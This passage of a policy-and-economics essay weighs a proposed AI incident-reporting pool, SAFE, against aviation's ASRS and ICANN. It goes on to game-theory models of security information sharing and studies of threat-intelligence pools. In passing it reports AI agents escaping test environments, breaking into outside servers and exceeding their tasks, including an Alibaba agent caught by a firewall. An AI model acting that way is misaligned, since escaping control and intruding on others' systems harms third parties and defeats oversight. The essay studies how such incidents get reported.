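Keeping companies anonymous would also be difficult. TinyFish notes that the drafters list removing identities as a design principle but have not put it into practice. SAFE could hardly return a company's name and keep no record of it, as NASA does, because it would expect an update from the same company within 90 days. The company would also have told its victims what happened, and might have published its own account within 30 days. After a real break-in, confidentiality would therefore protect the technical details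 more than the company's identity. It would be more valuable for near misses, where nobody outside the company needs to know who was involved.

The two systems also differ in who files the report. Accascina filed his own, and he mentions that it didn't go through an employer with a commercial interest in the outcome. A SAFE report would come from an organisation, so an engineer who noticed an agent probing a stranger's server would have to persuade managers, and probably lawyers, before a report reached SAFE. The aviation system avoids that stage, which may matter as much to its success as the immunity does. SAFE could do the same by accepting reports directly from employees, though they would then need protection from their employers.

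ASRS does not extend its protection to accidents, which a separate government agency investigates in the United States, so the Linux Foundation's description of ASRS as a system for analysing flight accidents is not quite right. Most of what SAFE would require companies to report, such as a break-in or a leak of confidential data, looks more like an accident than like a misheard radio call. The better aviation model for those cases may be the accident investigator, who can demand evidence and doesn't have to rely on people to volunteer it.

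*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, supports this view. It argues that the voluntary investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It also argues that existing reporting rules do not reliably guarantee an independent investigation. SAFE's reviews might be more thorough than a company's own, but nothing in the public descriptions of the draft would let SAFE compel a member to answer.

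### Accascina's criticism and a reply

Accascina thinks the comparison with ASRS is sound, and that AI companies need somewhere to admit failures without each one leading to a lawsuit or a scandal. His main objection is to who would have custody of the reports. NASA, which runs ASRS, is a public body with no commercial stake in aviation, whereas the participating companies would be at the centre of SAFE. Standards bodies, like governments, could only observe, and he found no role in the draft for any international public institution.

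He compares this with the early management of internet names and addresses. In 1998 the US government published a plan that led to ICANN, a private non-profit that coordinates them. He argues that ICANN worked quickly and competently, but that other countries did not fully accept its authority until the United States gave up its special oversight role in 2016. He wants SAFE to commit to wider participation before its pilot, because by the end of it the founding members will have settled what counts as an incident and will hold all the evidence collected.

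The analogy with ICANN is imperfect because there can be several pools of AI incidents. The internet needs a single coordinated set of names, so countries that disliked ICANN had no alternative. Early choices may still be hard to undo. For instance, if SAFE's first categories left out agents that misuse public forms, later members might inherit years of data with few examples of that problem.

Accascina wants public institutions to help design the categories, reporting formats and tests, and to spread the lessons to countries far from the main AI companies. He suggests the OECD, the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the International Telecommunication Union. He would not give them a veto or access to confidential reports, which makes his remedy mild given the problem he describes. Their involvement might make SAFE more legitimate, but SAFE would still have no equivalent of NASA, because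 no public body would hold the reports.

In the United States, NIST is a plausible candidate to keep SAFE's confidential reports. It writes standards and, like NASA, has no power to punish the companies it works with. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans a community in which organisations would exchange lessons from AI incidents, as well as voluntary principles for agents that go beyond their task during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST and two US security agencies had already issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents in October, including notifying the government. But exchanging lessons is very different from keeping confidential reports, which NIST has not offered to do for SAFE. Companies outside the United States might also hesitate to report their failures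 to an American agency, particularly one that works with the National Security Agency.

Accascina also thinks SAFE should share its lessons more widely. The Linux Foundation expects SAFE to publish tests, detection rules and guidance "where appropriate". Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but make lessons public by default. SAFE could withhold a lesson only for documented reasons, for a limited time and subject to review. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but could not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. He argues that many people who build AI are outside any list of members, and that if they keep repeating a known mistake, members will eventually suffer from it too.

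This seems right for most lessons. A recommendation to block outgoing connections gives attackers almost nothing, and Alder's competitors gain little from knowing that some unnamed company needed it. Companies would have less reason to join, but members could get early access for a short period, which would fit Accascina's condition that exceptions have a time limit.

In a comment below the essay, a reader named Justin Philip Flores argued that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity in return, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same after a summer of escaped agents. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place even if the pilot doesn't report it, whereas an AI company's failures are much less visible. He gave the example of ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected it escaping,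 and the team training it at first assumed this was an ordinary security incident. They traced the activity to their agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps against its training records. They then mentioned the episode in a much longer research paper that the media did not notice for months.

Accascina's own story supports Flores. A controller might well have seen his plane inside the restricted airspace, so he had good reason to file a report promptly and secure his immunity. A developer whose agent gets into a server unnoticed doesn't fear discovery and gets no reward for reporting it. Accascina conceded the point but answered that SAFE would at least offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

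A common record could make failures more visible if victims as well as developers reported to it. If Hugging Face had filed the intruder's account name in July with a pool that OpenAI also belonged to, the pool's staff could have asked every member running agents to check its logs for that account. Such a pool would not have helped the organisations that never noticed Anthropic's models, and developers would have to join it. But it would give a developer some reason to report early, because its victim might already have reported the incident.

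## Economic models: when competitors gain by sharing

A developer that reports an incident bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to join ISACs. Their models are much simpler than real companies, but they help work out how likely discovery has to be before a company is better off reporting honestly.

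### A game with two firms

Suppose two AI developers, Elm and Rowan, agree to tell each other about their agents' failures. Each has one incident to report per round, which could be a month or a quarter. Reading the other's report is worth v to a firm, and making its own costs c, where v is larger than c. The firms and all the numbers in this game are made up for illustration.

If they play a single round, Elm does better by withholding, whatever Rowan does. If Rowan reports, Elm gets v − c by reporting and v by withholding. If Rowan withholds, Elm loses c by reporting and nothing by withholding. Rowan faces the same choice, so neither reports and both get nothing, although each would have gotten v − c if both had reported. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

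Repeating the game can change the outcome, because Rowan can stop sharing if Elm does. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a firm values a gain next round compared with the same gain now. If d is 0.9, a gain of 10 next round is worth 9 today. Reporting in every round is worth (v − c)/(1 − d) to Elm in total. If Elm withholds and Rowan notices, Elm gets v once and nothing afterwards. Reporting is at least as good when (v − c)/(1 − d) ≥ v, which simplifies to d ≥ c/v. If v is 10 and c is 8, the firms can keep sharing if d is at least 0.8.

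This depends on the firms not knowing when the game will end. If both know that a trial will stop after the fourth round, they have nothing to lose by withholding in that round. Since each expects the other to withhold in the fourth round, neither has a reason to report in the third, and so on back to the start. A SAFE pilot may therefore work better if its organisers promise that honest participants can stay on afterwards.

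The condition also assumes that Rowan always notices. Suppose instead that Rowan discovers a withheld incident with probability p and then ends the arrangement for good. By withholding, Elm saves c today but risks losing all its future gains, which are worth d(v − c)/(1 − d) today. Reporting pays if c is no more than p times that amount, so the condition is:

p ≥ c(1 − d) / (d(v − c))

If v is 10, d is 0.9 and c is 4, Elm's future gains are worth 54, so p must be at least 4/54, or about 7%. If c is 8, those gains are worth only 18, so p must be at least 8/18, or about 44%. Doubling the cost makes the required chance of discovery six times as high, because Elm saves twice as much by withholding and has a third as much to lose.

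The same formula gives the highest reporting cost at which the two firms would keep sharing:

| Chance that a withheld incident comes to light | Highest cost of a report (v = 10, d = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 8.2 |
| 100% | 9.0 |

Legal exposure therefore discourages reporting most when incidents are hard to observe. When an agent breaks into a company that keeps good logs, the break-in is likely to be discovered, so the developer may report it even if its lawyers expect trouble. A near miss inside a company's own test environment might have a 1% chance of being discovered, so the developer would report it only if doing so involved almost no burden or risk. That probably rules out having lawyers review every report.

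There is no good estimate of c for a report to SAFE. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites research showing that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of an ordinary breach being announced. A confidential report should cost much less unless it leaks.

Concealment can also hurt a company in ways that the basic game leaves out. If getting caught caused a scandal that reduced Elm's payoff by another 18 units, the required chance of discovery at c = 8 would fall from 44% to 22%. OpenAI's experience with the German wiki suggests that such scandals happen, though perhaps they are not large enough to change a company's behaviour.

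### Free riding on a partner's spending

Companies may withhold security information even when sharing it is free and harmless. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) reaches this result with a model of two firms that each spend on security and share some fraction of what they learn. The model assumes that disclosure does not harm a firm's reputation and that neither firm profits when the other is breached. Information from its partner reduces a firm's risk much as if the firm had itself spent part of what the partner spent on security. Each firm then chooses its spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected losses from a breach.

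In one example, two firms working alone would spend 10 and 8 units on security. When the larger spender shares a quarter of what it learns and the other shares half, they cut their spending to about 6.9 and 6.3, and each remains exactly as secure as before.

But the larger spender can do even better if it stops sharing while its partner continues. According to the paper's formulas, the partner would have to go back to spending 8, and the larger spender would still receive half the benefit of that spending, so it could reach its usual level of security by spending only 6. The partner has a similar incentive to stop sharing, and if both stop, they go back to spending 10 and 8. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms left to choose for themselves would share nothing.

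This is a form of free riding, which means using what others contribute to a pool while contributing little or nothing. It affects spending as well as sharing. If the two firms in the example had to share at those rates, they would spend about 13 units between them, less than the roughly 15 that would minimise their combined costs, because neither firm counts the benefit of its own spending to the other.

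Sharing doesn't always make firms safer, either. In another of the paper's examples, a firm that starts receiving its partner's information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is better off because it saves more than the extra risk costs it. Its customers might not be, and the model leaves out losses to anyone but the two firms. This omission is serious for AI agents, since in most of the 2026 cases the agent harmed an outsider.

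The model fits sharing tools and methods better than sharing incident reports. A company that develops an expensive test for agents may well hope that its competitors will develop the next one, but what it learns from an agent's escape depends less on its research budget.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues proposed that the sharing body charge each firm for the other's actual losses from breaches and pay it a fixed subsidy, equal to the losses the other would expect if both shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then want to prevent its partner's breaches as much as its own, and if both did share and spend that way, the charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. The body would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. OpenAI seems unlikely to agree to pay for Google's breaches. Gordon and colleagues also mention simpler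 options, such as membership fees that depend on how much a firm shares.

### Rivals for the same customers

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that compete on price. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share with each other, then set their prices. Sharing hurts a firm if the information leaks, because some customers stop buying and others switch to the rival. The paper cites a case from January 2003, when Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, a US security reporting centre. The company said CERT had given third parties, including potential competitors, details of flaws the company had reported to it.

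Sharing has two benefits in this model. A firm can reach a given level of security more cheaply with its rival's information, and customers trust a firm more when they know it learns from others. Gal-Or and Ghose had security vendors in mind. These vendors' large corporate customers may buy more once they see that the products have improved.

In one economic model, rivals share more security information when their products are more alike. When one firm shares, demand for its rival's product rises, so the rival can charge more. The sharing firm can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. Firms with similar products gain the most from this because they would otherwise keep undercutting each other. Part of the benefit of sharing therefore comes from customers paying higher prices.

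Larger firms also share more in the model, since an improvement is worth more to a company with more sales. Sharing encourages investment, because when a rival shares more, a firm invests and shares more itself. Gordon and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing discourages investment.

Some of these results follow fairly directly from the assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a little sharing raises demand by more than leaks reduce it, and that the reverse is true once firms share everything, so the firms in their model share something but not everything. If sharing by one firm reduced demand for the other's product, neither would share at all.

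It is uncertain whether that condition holds for AI developers. A bank that learns a developer belongs to a pool may feel safer buying its agents, but a bank that reads about another developer's escaped agents may delay buying any. Keeping reports confidential would help prevent that delay, but the bank could then see only that the developer was a member, not whether it had ever reported anything.

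Security vendors and AI developers also face different threats. Abrardi, Comino and Grassini (2025), in *The economics of cyber risk*, a survey of the field, note that when one firm improves its defences, attackers may find its weaker neighbours more attractive. A firm could therefore have a selfish reason to keep a good defence secret. That reason doesn't apply when an agent goes wrong without an attacker, since preventing an accident at Rowan doesn't make one more likely at Elm.

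### Larger pools and unreliable monitors

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) analyses a repeated game like Elm and Rowan's, but with any number of firms. In the simplest version, every report is worth the same to each of the other members. All members are better off if they all report than if none do, provided that this value is greater than the cost of a report divided by the number of other members. In a pool of 122, the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance in October, a report that cost one firm 121 units would have to be worth only slightly more than 1 unit to each of the others. A large pool can therefore create a lot of value from reports that help each member only a little. But the firm would still save 121 units by not reporting.

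The gain shrinks if members report the same thing. Naghizadeh and Liu also consider a version of their model in which each additional report adds less than the last. With enough overlap, the drawbacks of full reporting by everyone can outweigh the benefits, and it might be better for only some members to report. Agent incidents could overlap a good deal when companies share a supplier, as Irregular's customers did.

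Elm and Rowan's simple threat doesn't work well in a large pool. If one of 122 members conceals an incident, closing the pool would also punish the other 121. The members need a way to tell who is concealing, so they can penalise that company alone.

In the paper, an outside monitor, such as a government or research group, publishes a rating of each firm's honesty. The monitor detects concealment with probability α and wrongly suspects an honest firm with a smaller probability, ε. The paper proves that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost complete disclosure despite the monitor's errors.

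A less accurate monitor needs larger penalties. In the paper's two-firm example, when the monitor suspects one firm and clears the other, the suspect loses future benefits to the other. If the firms are treated symmetrically, the amount is the cost of disclosure divided by α − ε, where α is the chance that the monitor catches a concealer and ε is the chance that it wrongly suspects an honest firm. With a monitor that catches 90% of concealers and wrongly suspects 10% of honest firms, the penalty is 1.25 times the cost of disclosure. At 60% and 40%, it is five times. When the scheme works, both firms report honestly, so every penalty falls on an innocent firm, which a real company might not tolerate for long.

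The members can also do without a monitor by telling one another whom they suspect. This works with more than two firms if a member's accusations never affect its own payoff, so that it has no reason to lie. Rival developers would find that condition hard to meet, because an accusation that became public could win the accuser customers.

Naghizadeh and Liu didn't work out how patient firms must be for a given quality of monitoring. They also assumed that the monitor has a better than even chance of catching a firm that conceals information. That seems possible for break-ins, since victims and outside researchers can notice them. But a monitor without access to a developer's logs would do little better than guess at near misses inside that developer's systems.

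### Audits, fines and honest ignorance

Governments can replace the threat of exclusion with a fine. In the model by Laube and Böhme, firms must report breaches to an authority, which audits some of the firms that report nothing and fines any it finds had a breach. A firm will report what it knows if the chance of an audit is at least the cost of disclosure divided by the sum of that cost and the fine. If disclosure costs 0.2 units and the fine is 1, the authority has to audit one in six of the firms that report nothing. SAFE has announced neither audits nor fines, so it would have to rely on members valuing their continued membership in the pool.

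An audit can find an unreported breach but cannot establish whether the firm knew about it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of their breaches, an assumption they call optimistic. Abrardi and colleagues similarly note that small firms may report few attacks in surveys because they lack the tools to notice them or want to protect their reputations. Anthropic had nothing to report about its earliest break-in until it reread its logs about three months later. A fine for not reporting it earlier would have punished poor monitoring, which might be useful, but not concealment.

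Laube and Böhme found that compulsory reporting reduces total costs only when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure is cheap, firms are good at detecting breaches, and the authority gives useful advice. If the authority audits too often, firms spend more on security than is worthwhile.

A companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), distinguishes between detecting breaches and preventing them. It suggests that firms under a duty to report would spend too much on detection and too little on prevention. More detection would be welcome after a summer in which several developers were slow to notice what their agents had done, but it would not make up for leaving test environments connected to the internet.

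*Duopoly insurers’ incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) models two competing insurers that must share their data on cyber risk, and questions the merits of this requirement. Even when the law requires a company to submit a report, the company still decides how much effort to put into its quality.

### Where the models disagree

Economists broadly agree that companies share too little information about cyber risks. Laube and Böhme's survey of this research, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, attributes the shortfall to companies acting in their own interest. Economists agree much less on what makes companies share more.

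Economic models disagree about whether sharing information replaces security spending or encourages it. Gordon and colleagues focus on costs, and in their model a firm that gets useful information for free spends less on security. Gal-Or and Ghose focus on customers, who reward firms that share and invest. A bank using AI agents for internal paperwork probably resembles the firms in the first model, while CrowdStrike, whose customers pay it for security, is closer to those in the second.

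The economic models also conflict over close competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose expect more sharing between firms whose products are similar. But in a model by Liu and colleagues, which Laube and Böhme describe in their paper on reporting to authorities, firms share willingly if the information they protect is complementary (worth more in combination) and refuse if either firm's information could substitute for the other's. The first model concerns products and the second concerns stored information, but both are relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic. They sell similar AI models, and a thief who wanted a frontier model could make do with either company's. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

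Laube and Böhme describe other models in which the result depends on how connected the firms are. Hausken found that firms share more when a breach at one is more likely to harm the other, and share nothing when there is no such connection. Developers that use the same test supplier are connected in this way, and may be more willing to share than those that do everything themselves. Gao and colleagues studied whether a central planner could improve on firms' own choices, and found that it always does in one paper but only sometimes in another.

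These results are mathematical, and the papers do not test them on real companies or in a laboratory. Gordon and colleagues called for rigorous empirical studies in 2003, noting that the little evidence available suggested minimal sharing among ISAC members. The link between reciprocity and sharing in the Swiss survey fits the repeated game, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other. An experiment could test the model directly by paying volunteers to play Elm and Rowan's game, keeping the cost of a report fixed and varying the chance of discovery. If the model is right, sharing at c = 4 should be much more stable when that chance is 15% than when it is 2%.

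Economists have only begun to adapt this work to AI. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed incentives for joining an AI sharing body among their suggestions for future projects. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), from the same month, presents a related economic model of the release of new AI systems, which can help software companies fix flaws and help attackers exploit them. A frontier developer first chooses a release policy, which determines how much access the defender and the attacker each get, and then they respond. The paper does not cover incident sharing, but a similar imbalance would exist in an incident pool, because a frontier developer's decisions affect the risks that the other members face.

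### Vendors, chip makers and developers

Unlike Elm and Rowan, the companies that might join SAFE are not identical. The next table applies the same formula, again with d at 0.9, to different kinds of company. The values and costs are guesses meant to show how the differences matter.

| Company | Value of others' reports (v) | Cost of its own reports (c) | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
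| Chip maker | 4 | 1 | 4% |
| Security vendor | 10 | 5 | 11% |
| Frontier developer, with other frontier developers in the pool | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Frontier developer, with none of the others in the pool | 6 | 8 | It never pays |

A security vendor gains a lot from other members' reports because it can quickly build what it learns into its products. But it also sells its data, so each report it shares gives away some of what it sells. A chip maker such as NVIDIA loses no sales of security data by sharing, and benefits indirectly if customers trust agents enough to buy more computing power. It would have more to lose from sharing an incident that involved one of its own open models.

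The frontier developer's own models cause the reportable events. It faces most of the legal and commercial risk and would probably file most of the reports, so it could easily resent members that report nothing. Some of those members would be free riding and others might have had no incidents, but it would be hard to tell which.

The last two rows of the table may help explain why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all stayed out of the alliance, although Anthropic gave a different reason. A developer probably learns most from companies that run similar models at a similar scale, so the first of the four to join would take on the full burden of reporting and get much less in return than if the others had joined too. All four might be willing to join together even if none would join alone. The Frontier Model Forum, which already brings them together, would be a natural place to arrange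 this.

A safe harbour would lower c. If it cut a developer's cost from 8 to 4, with v at 10, the required chance of discovery would fall from 44% to 7%. Reports from victims would also help, by raising p.

Publishing the pool's lessons makes expulsion much less of a threat, because an expelled company can still read them. Suppose that v is 10 and c is 4, and that the remaining members keep publishing lessons worth 5 units a round to the expelled company. The chance of discovery needed then rises from 7% to 44%. This is a drawback of Gabriel Accascina's proposal to make lessons public by default, though the benefit to everyone outside the pool could easily outweigh it. Giving members a short period of early access would avoid most of the problem. If the lessons were worth only 1 unit to the expelled company by the time it could read them, the chance needed would be 9%.

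## Measurements of security data pools already in use

SAFE has no results to measure yet. Security companies have exchanged lists of malicious files, addresses and websites for decades, but evidence of the benefits is limited. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016), in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, noted that people widely regard sharing as important for fighting cybercrime, but that little research had quantified its benefits. Most studies count the data in a pool, which is much easier than finding out whether the data stopped an attack. The best exception is a 2008 study of fake bank websites.

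### What rivals lost by keeping their lists apart

A phishing site imitates a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Banks hired take-down companies to find these sites and get them removed. Each company kept its own list of sites, which it might sell to customers but did not share with rivals. If a company found a site imitating a bank that had hired a rival, it did nothing, because nobody was paying it to act, and the rival might never hear about the site.

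Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, analysed six months of phishing-site lists. Two take-down companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other. For sites imitating one company's client banks, the researchers could therefore compare how long the sites stayed online when that company knew about them and when it did not.

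*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them late. This explained why the companies estimated that they removed sites within hours, while the researchers had measured average lifetimes of several days. The companies were quick to remove only the sites they knew about.

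The gap was even larger for the bank used as an example in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"* (Clayton, 2008). Sites that only the bank's own take-down company found lasted 21 hours on average, while sites that only others found lasted 254 hours. The medians were 0 and 40 hours, so a minority of very long-lived sites accounted for much of the difference.

Clayton also estimated how much the two companies' client banks would have gained from sharing:

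| Six-month totals | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| Time that phishing sites stayed online | 1,005,000 hours | 78,000 hours |
| Estimated time if the companies had shared | 418,000 hours | 61,000 hours |
| Money at risk | $276 million | $32 million |
| Estimated money at risk if they had shared | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Difference | $163 million | $3.5 million |

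The hours were measured, but the dollar amounts are rougher estimates. In an earlier version of the calculation, which covered three months, the researchers assumed that each site had 8.5 victims a day and that each victim lost $572. Company A missed 2,219 sites, which stayed up about 98 hours longer than if A had known about them. That meant about 35 extra victims per site, or $44 million in total losses. Sites that A found late added another $18 million.

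The comparison isn't a true experiment, because nobody decided at random which sites A would know about. A site on an obscure server might be hard both to find and to remove, in which case a tip from B would have helped less than the estimate assumes. Some of Clayton's other figures partly address this problem because they cover only sites on free web hosting services. They concern a company that looked for sites imitating its own brand. The 240 sites it knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, and the 155 it missed lasted 114.7 hours. Because all these sites were on similar services, differences in hosting probably don't explain most of the gap.

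Sharing would have helped A's banks far more than B's, so B had less reason to share its list. In the three-month sample, A missed 31% of the sites imitating its clients, while B missed 5%. B's list may have been better, though Clayton warned that it might just have resembled the researchers' other sources more closely. A also worked for larger banks, which criminals imitated more often.

Even a complete list would not have been enough. One criminal gang set up websites that each imitated up to 25 banks at once. Both take-down companies, A and B, tracked the gang's sites but waited until it targeted their own clients before removing any. When the gang was targeting neither company's clients, A and B knew about many of the sites it launched, but nobody was paying them to remove those sites. Sites launched on those days lasted about 141 hours on average, compared with about 41 hours for sites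 launched when the gang was targeting clients of both companies.

### How much one company's data helps another

The take-down companies were all looking for the same thing, so one company's list was immediately useful to another. Companies that face different kinds of abuse have less to offer each other. *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016) tested this with an experimental exchange built from the records of six Google services, including Gmail, YouTube and ReCaptcha, which asks visitors to prove that they are human. Over two weeks in April 2015, the services recorded abuse from 45 million internet addresses.

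The researchers measured how much of the abuse against one service came from addresses that another service had reported on the same day, and found an average of 14%. The highest share was for fake accounts, 43% of which came from addresses that had failed ReCaptcha's tests. But honest people fail those tests too, and when the researchers counted only addresses that failed more than 90% of the time, the figure fell to 10%.

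Acting on the shared data was harder than collecting it. Many people can use the same internet address, for example in an office, and 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic. Blocking every address on another service's list could have turned away up to 16% of legitimate new users, though some of those users may have been undetected abusers. The data also went out of date quickly, with 66% of the addresses causing trouble on only one day out of 14. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommended that reports expire, and suggested using them as one piece of evidence among several.

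This was an easy test in one respect, because all six services belonged to Google and none had to worry about helping a competitor. The researchers also matched reports by day, which doesn't show that a warning would have arrived before the attack, so a real exchange might have caught less than 14%. But each service defined abuse in its own way, a problem that companies also face when they try to pool reports about AI agents.

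Companies can also buy information about attackers, and leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for it. Licence terms usually prevent researchers from studying what customers get. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. The researchers had access because one of them worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of the leading vendors.

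Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domain names and 2.5% of the file fingerprints they listed for those groups appeared in both feeds. In a smaller sample from late 2018, the few indicators that both vendors listed appeared in one feed more than a month before the other, on average. The paid feeds also shared almost no indicators with four free ones.

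These results suggest that each vendor misses a lot, so combining their data could improve coverage considerably. But nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so the study can't measure how much either vendor misses. It covers only two vendors and the topics one customer had chosen, and the researchers could match only about 30% of the indicators to attacker groups on a common list.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid data, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Gaps in coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. They were more concerned about their analysts' time, and preferred small, selective feeds that raised fewer false alarms. A team leader at an oil and gas company said that other companies in the sector often passed on information earlier than the paid vendors did. This is one person's experience, but earlier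 warning is the kind of benefit an ISAC should provide.

To track how information moves between companies, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, put recognisable network addresses into program files, submitted the files and watched where the addresses turned up. Once the information spread, somebody almost always disrupted the apparent threat. But some vendors shared only part of what they extracted, and others took hours or days to share it. So even in a network that shares well, one slow or selective member can leave the others waiting.

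Analysts face a similar problem with written reports, which are closer to what SAFE would collect. Publishing many reports doesn't by itself make them comparable. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026), a study of twenty years of public reporting on cyber threats, attributes the fragmented understanding of attackers and their victims to a lack of structured datasets.

### Who contributes, and what survives checking

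The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition came close to removing the commercial obstacles to sharing. Joshua Saxe, a specialist at the security company Sophos, founded it in March 2020 to fight criminals exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join its Slack group, and anyone could use its list of malicious websites without paying or contributing. Within three months the coalition had more than 4,000 members.

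Very few members of the threat-sharing coalition studied in *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) supplied data. The team joined openly as researchers and tracked the coalition's work. By July, 738 people had access to the group where members submitted threat indicators, but only 47 had submitted any, and ten of those had made 90% of the contributions. Contributions were also concentrated at PhishTank, a volunteer project that collects reports of phishing sites, where the top ten contributors made about 70% of submissions.

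Many of the other members probably had nothing to submit, and some may have helped in discussions, so they weren't necessarily all free riding in a harmful way. Sharing a public list with one more reader also takes almost no extra resources, and by May computers at more than 60,000 internet addresses had used it. The coalition's greater weakness was its dependence on so few people. Activity peaked within two weeks, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day.

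The coalition also struggled to check what its members sent. It used VirusTotal, a service that runs files and web links through scanners from many security vendors. The coalition automatically added a website to the list if at least ten of the 84 scanners flagged it, and dropped it if fewer than four did. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest. About 5% of the websites that members submitted through the group made it onto the list. Those submissions made up 1.2% of the final list, and most of the other entries came from security companies.

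This kept false alarms low, but it favoured threats that the security industry already knew about. Other defenders had already acted against 58% of the websites when the coalition added them to its list. For websites connected with COVID-19, this fell to 25%, so the coalition did contribute something new on its own subject. However, only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list concerned COVID-19, and most of the rest was ordinary phishing and other abuse.

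The researchers also visited 250 websites within four hours of their being listed. They found five COVID-related scams, 21 examples of other abuse and three legitimate sites, while 71% of the sites were unavailable. They did the same with a list from DomainTools, where 6% of the sites were COVID-related scams and 13% were legitimate, including a Wuhan-based seller of welding equipment. Stricter checking would have kept that business off the list, but might also have removed some real scams.

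Bouwman and colleagues could see when a website was added to the list and when other defenders acted against it, but not how many people the list protected. Companies were also unusually willing during the pandemic to give away data that they would normally sell. If a pool attracts so few contributors even then, an ordinary voluntary pool might well do worse.

Data can also be hard to use after it has been published. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about 6 million items from ten public sources, dating from October 2014 to April 2023. All used STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information between computers. The format can describe attackers, their methods and the relationships between them, but more than 90% of the items were just web addresses or signatures of malicious files.

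The sources produced an average of 2,063 unique items a day. The testing laboratory AV-TEST was recording more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, so the shared data could have covered only a small fraction of them. The comparison is a little unfair because one good detection rule can catch many related programs, but Jin and colleagues found such rules in only 0.09% of the indicators. More than half of the indicators contained ordinary descriptive text, which a person would have to read and convert into a form a computer could use.

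Speed depended on the type of data. About 72% of web addresses appeared in the public sources no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal. File signatures arrived much later, even though about half of malicious programs are active for only a day. The study also found incorrect information in 19% of the entries on attackers. It covers only public sources, and private pools may do better because their members know one another. Like most of this research, it measures the quality of the data and can only suggest how many attacks the data prevented.

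### Rules that make members contribute

Moore and Clayton's results gave take-down companies a good reason to share, but the companies weren't convinced. Eric Olson, a vice president at one of them, Cyveillance, replied under the Light Blue Touchpaper post that detection required heavy investment. He argued that the strongest companies would leave the business if they had to give their data to weaker competitors, and that banks would be worse off as a result.

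Moore responded in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* by proposing that take-down companies send their full lists to a trusted third party, which would combine them and share them with all members at once. An auditor would work out who had helped whom. Suppose company A finds 200 sites imitating company B's client that B had missed, and B finds 100 such sites for A. B would pay A a finder's fee for the difference of 100 sites.

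A company might try to avoid the fee by copying a site from the shared list and claiming to have found it independently. Moore suggested planting a few fake addresses in the list, so that any company claiming to have found one would reveal that it had copied it. Commenters pointed out that a dishonest company could also create phishing sites to "find" them, or submit large numbers of unchecked addresses. A commenter from another take-down company, PhishLabs, added that many companies got their data from internet providers under contracts that did not allow them to share it.

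Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that Moore tried unsuccessfully to persuade the take-down companies to share their lists. Rivalry alone can't explain the refusal, because antivirus companies had been exchanging samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. Each antivirus company could build its own detection from a shared sample, whereas a take-down company's list was a large part of what it had to sell.

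VirusTotal dealt with a similar dispute in 2016, when established antivirus companies complained that newer competitors were using their scanning results without contributing anything in return. That May, VirusTotal announced that security vendors could keep receiving other vendors' results through its data service only if they added their own scanner to its public site. New scanners also needed proof of independent testing or certification.

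Under this rule, a vendor either provides a scanner or doesn't, and anyone who uses the site can see which. VirusTotal doesn't score contributions. Once added, a scanner contributes automatically by giving a verdict on files that other people submit. CrowdStrike added its scanner that August, which suggests that the rule had some effect, though CrowdStrike may have had other reasons. The 84 scanners that Bouwman and colleagues counted are consistent with a healthy pool, but they don't show how many vendors would have taken part without the rule. A vendor could also comply by supplying a weaker scanner than the one it sells.

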